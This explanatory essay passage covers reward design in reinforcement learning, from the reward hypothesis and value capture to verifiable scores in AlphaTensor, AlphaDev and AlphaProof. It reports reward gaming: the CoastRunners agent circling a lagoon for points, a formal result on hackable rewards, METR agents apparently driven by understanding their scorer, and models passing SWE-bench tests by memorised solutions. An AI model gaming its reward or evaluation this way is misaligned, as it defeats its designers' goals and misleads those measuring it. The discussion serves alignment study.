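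AlphaZero is one of Silver and colleagues' main examples. It was rewarded only for the game's result, yet it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier Go researchers had treated as separate problems. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that the general claim is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that the paper offers no specific evidence for it. Silver and colleagues do call it a conjecture, and they do not guarantee how much experience an agent would need.

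Even if their hypothesis is right, it is only about abilities. A very intelligent agent could run the pebble company and still quarry every cliff, which nobody would want. If almost any reward can produce intelligence, an agent's intelligence is no evidence that its designers chose a good reward. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022) focus their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, on this difference between a capable system and an aligned one, which pursues what people want.

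In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose taking rewards from measured consequences. Language models often learn from people who judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, and a judge can't reward a good idea that they fail to recognise. Silver and Sutton would instead ask the people who ate a cake whether it was tasty, or reward a language tutor for its student's exam results. If a user asked an assistant to improve their fitness, a neural network could combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The system would adjust this combination based on how satisfied the user reported being.

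Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that learns everything from its own experience. This description comes from Huang and Lin, investors in the company, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, and is evidence only of the company's ambition.

### When one reward can express a goal

*Reward is enough* discusses what an agent would learn from a given reward. Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" is about whether a reward can express the goal in the first place. It holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes".

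Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what this requires. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries that produce different histories with given probabilities. A reward for each step can represent these preferences only if they meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
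|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good | Having no ranking between a just outcome and a merciful one, without being indifferent |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, at the same odds, keeps their order | Earning as much as possible while keeping the risk of a crash at or below 1% |
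| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of death, however small, to gain a dollar |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step | Wanting a different dish at lunch and at dinner |

If all five hold, the value U of a history is

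U(first step, then the rest) = *r*(first step) + γ(first step) · U(the rest),

where *r* is the reward and an empty history is worth 0. The discount γ can differ from step to step. A plain sum, with γ always equal to 1, needs a stricter condition called additivity, according to *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022).

The two meals show how the fifth condition fails. Suppose a robot cook can make fish or pasta, and its owner wants variety. At dinner, pasta has to earn more reward than fish after a fish lunch, but less after a pasta lunch. The reward for dinner depends only on dinner, so it can't meet both requirements. Letting the reward also depend on what the robot served at lunch fixes this. If the first four conditions hold, a designer can always reward each step by how much it changes the value of the whole history, though this may require remembering everything that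 has happened.

The crash limit is harder to repair. Suppose a taxi company can choose plan A, which earns 1 with no risk, or plan B, which earns 3 with a 2% risk of a crash. The limit rules out B, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the company carries out its plan or keeps the taxi in the garage, which earns nothing and risks nothing. Plan A then earns 0.5 on average, and plan B earns 1.5 with a 1% risk, which the limit allows. The company now prefers B, so its preferences violate independence.

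Completeness, the requirement that any two options be comparable, matters most for the claim that value can't be scored at all. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can encode only goals that meet this requirement. Someone torn between becoming a judge and becoming a nurse usually stays torn if one salary rises by a dollar, whereas a person who was exactly indifferent would take the better-paid job. The torn person still has to choose, but the choice doesn't necessarily reveal a ranking. Some human goals may therefore have no single correct score.

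Many other goals could satisfy the conditions, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for constructing the reward from preferences that do. But the procedure requires those preferences as input, and nobody has written down theirs for every possible future of a city. The score in use can therefore be a bad one even when a correct score exists.

### Clear values in games and elsewhere

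C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, thinks people enjoy games partly because games relieve them of this difficulty. In ordinary life it is hard to explain what we value, to settle conflicts between values and to know whether we have succeeded. A game gives players an explicit goal and an exact measure of success. Nguyen calls this value clarity.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems do so much good in games and so much harm elsewhere. In passages quoted by Reactor, he writes that simple scores in games "opened up the door to a whole world of delightful play", while simple metrics "killed what really mattered". Part of his answer is that a player can adopt a game's goal for the sake of the struggle and drop it afterwards. A critic on longform.social complains that Nguyen conflates games with metrics because both use mechanical scoring. But his argument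 depends on the player's freedom to drop the goal, which distinguishes games from metrics.

Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes what happens when people don't put the goal aside. Value capture occurs when someone has rich or still-developing values, their surroundings offer a simplified version, and the simplified version comes to dominate their decisions without being adapted to their circumstances. In his example, a couple on holiday in Europe with one of his relatives refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not reached their daily goals.

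A person can use a metric without undergoing value capture. They can aim for a daily step count, check after a few months whether they feel better, and change the target if they don't. They are still judging the target by their richer idea of health. Nguyen contrasts this with many applicants to American law schools, who once compared schools with different missions and had to think about what they wanted from a career. After a magazine began to publish rankings, most applicants aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them.

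Nguyen doubts that choosing better metrics would help much, because institutions need numbers that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. That uniformity also makes the numbers a bad fit for one person's life. England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the area could measure it. A distant official could work with acres, which are the same everywhere but leave out how much the land can grow.

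This is mainly an argument that existing scores are poor, with an explanation of why they will probably stay that way. Nguyen sometimes goes further. In an interview for Audible's *Once you know “The Score,” you’ll see it everywhere*, he says that the world is losing "precisely the thing that data can't capture". But he accepts that a shared, exact target can be worth its drawbacks when people must act together, as in cutting carbon emissions or raising vaccination rates. He sees much less to gain from everyone sharing one measure of fitness or good music.

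The fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton describe would also use step counts. Like Nguyen's careful walker, it could put the user's satisfaction ahead of the steps, because its reward is adjustable. But value capture could defeat this safeguard. The couple with the Fitbits had come to judge their days by their steps, so they might have reported being very satisfied with an assistant that kept them away from the opera.

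### What searching does to an imperfect score

A poor score can work well until someone optimizes it. Suppose each option has a true value V, and its score S is V plus an independent error. Let both V and the error follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since half of the variation in scores comes from the error,

expected V, given S = S × 1 / (1 + 1) = S/2.

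An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected value of 2. Only about one option in 430 scores 4 or more, and those that do usually have both a high value and a large positive error.

In this case a higher score is still better news, because an option that scores 6 has an expected value of 3. Large, rare errors are more dangerous. Suppose instead that the score is exactly right for 999 options in 1,000, but that one in 1,000 is worthless and gets a score of 10 because of a bug. An agent compares some number of options at random and picks the one with the highest score:

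| Options compared | Average score of the chosen option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

A designer who tested the score with 100 options would conclude that it works. With 10,000 options, the agent almost always finds the bug and gets an even higher score.

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, but none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect how well an agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

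DeepMind (2020) describes these points as an extra reward to guide learning, but OpenAI says they were the game's own score. The flaw was harmless when the players were people who knew they were in a race. The boat learned to do exactly what it was rewarded for, so this was not goal misgeneralisation.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* proves that such failures are hard to rule out. A pair of rewards is hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If an agent may use any policy, including those that choose actions at random, every pair is hackable unless one reward is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The result doesn't show that an agent will find a harmful policy. If the agent is limited to a finite set of policies, some pairs outside those two exceptions can't be hacked either.

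More capable agents can also study how they are scored. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation seemed to be driven mainly by understanding how the scorer worked.

### Real problems turned into games

Some problems outside games have a score without such gaps. Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes eight multiplications by the usual method. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Using his method twice handles 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Much of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, so even small reductions can matter.

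DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) turned the search for such shortcuts into a single-player game. A three-dimensional array of numbers represents the multiplication task. On each move, the player subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication. The goal is to reach all zeros in as few moves as possible. AlphaTensor used a method based on AlphaZero's to learn the game.

AlphaDev (2023) took a similar approach to sorting. Each move adds a low-level computer instruction to a program, and the system earns reward when the program sorts correctly and when it is short or fast. AlphaProof (2024) searches for mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by interacting with the proof checker.

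| System | Result | What has improved on it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | 4 × 4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 | Within days, Kauers and Moosbauer cut its 96 multiplications for 5 × 5 matrices in this arithmetic to 95, without a neural network. In 2025 DeepMind's AlphaEvolve needed 48 for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers |
| AlphaDev | Sorts three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five with 42 instead of 46; a standard C++ library adopted its sorting code | In 2023 Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster program for three numbers |
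| AlphaProof | Solved three of six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and reached silver-medal level together with a geometry program | In 2025 general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six and reached gold-medal level |

All three systems' answers could be checked quickly and exactly. A computer can add up AlphaTensor's simple arrays and compare the total with the original. Three different numbers can come in only six orders, so a computer can test a short sorting program on every order, and on ties. Lean rejects any proof that contains an invalid step. Since a wrong answer can't pass, there is no equivalent of the worthless option with a score of 10, and a longer search can only help.

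But the check covers only what the designers wrote down. Fewer multiplications don't always make a program faster, so DeepMind also trained AlphaTensor on measured running times for particular chips. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement matches the original question. People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and a mistake there could have led to a valid proof of the wrong claim. The language models of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which removed the need for translation but required human graders to check the answers.

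### When tests replace proof

Programming seems to offer the same advantage only in part. Its quick feedback is why Togelius and colleagues called it an unusually well-behaved game, but most software is too complicated to test on every input. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use 2 and 3, then 5 and 5. A program that always returns the second number passes both. Tests can also be too strict, for example if they require the exact wording of an error message that isn't in the instructions.

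SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading benchmark for programming, consists of 500 problems from real software projects. A model proposes a change to the code, and tests check whether it solves the problem. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate may well be lower among the other problems, which models failed less often.

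The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. The two flaws make each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original programmer's solution can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may reflect better memory more than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

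The same flaws that mislead readers of a benchmark would do more damage in training, because an agent rewarded by faulty tests would learn to satisfy those tests.

### Without an exact check

Most of what people want doesn't even have a reliable set of tests. After the CoastRunners experiment, OpenAI suggested letting agents imitate people, who nearly all try to finish the race, or asking people to rate the agent's behaviour. It also suggested training an agent on many games so that it could infer the usual goal of a racing game. OpenAI warned that this inference could fail in a new setting, for instance if an agent learned from racing games that driving off the road hardly matters. Imitation and ratings also restrict the agent to what people already know how to do or recognise, a limit that Silver and Sutton want to escape.

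Silver and Sutton propose to keep correcting the reward. People do this with each other when they notice someone gaming a target, and an agent told to make paperclips could have its reward changed once people showed concern. They admit that this gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that agents which act alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in. Correction works best when harm shows quickly and people can undo it. The harm from a bad cake recipe meets both conditions, but an agent rewarded for lower carbon dioxide readings might do great damage to an economy before anyone changed its reward.

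Some consequences also take years to measure. Silver and Sutton note that a new drug still needs real trials, however good the AI that designed it, and they think such delays may slow AI's self-improvement. The delays can tempt designers to reward an early sign of success, such as better blood test results. An agent could then spend years improving those results before anyone learned whether its patients lived longer.
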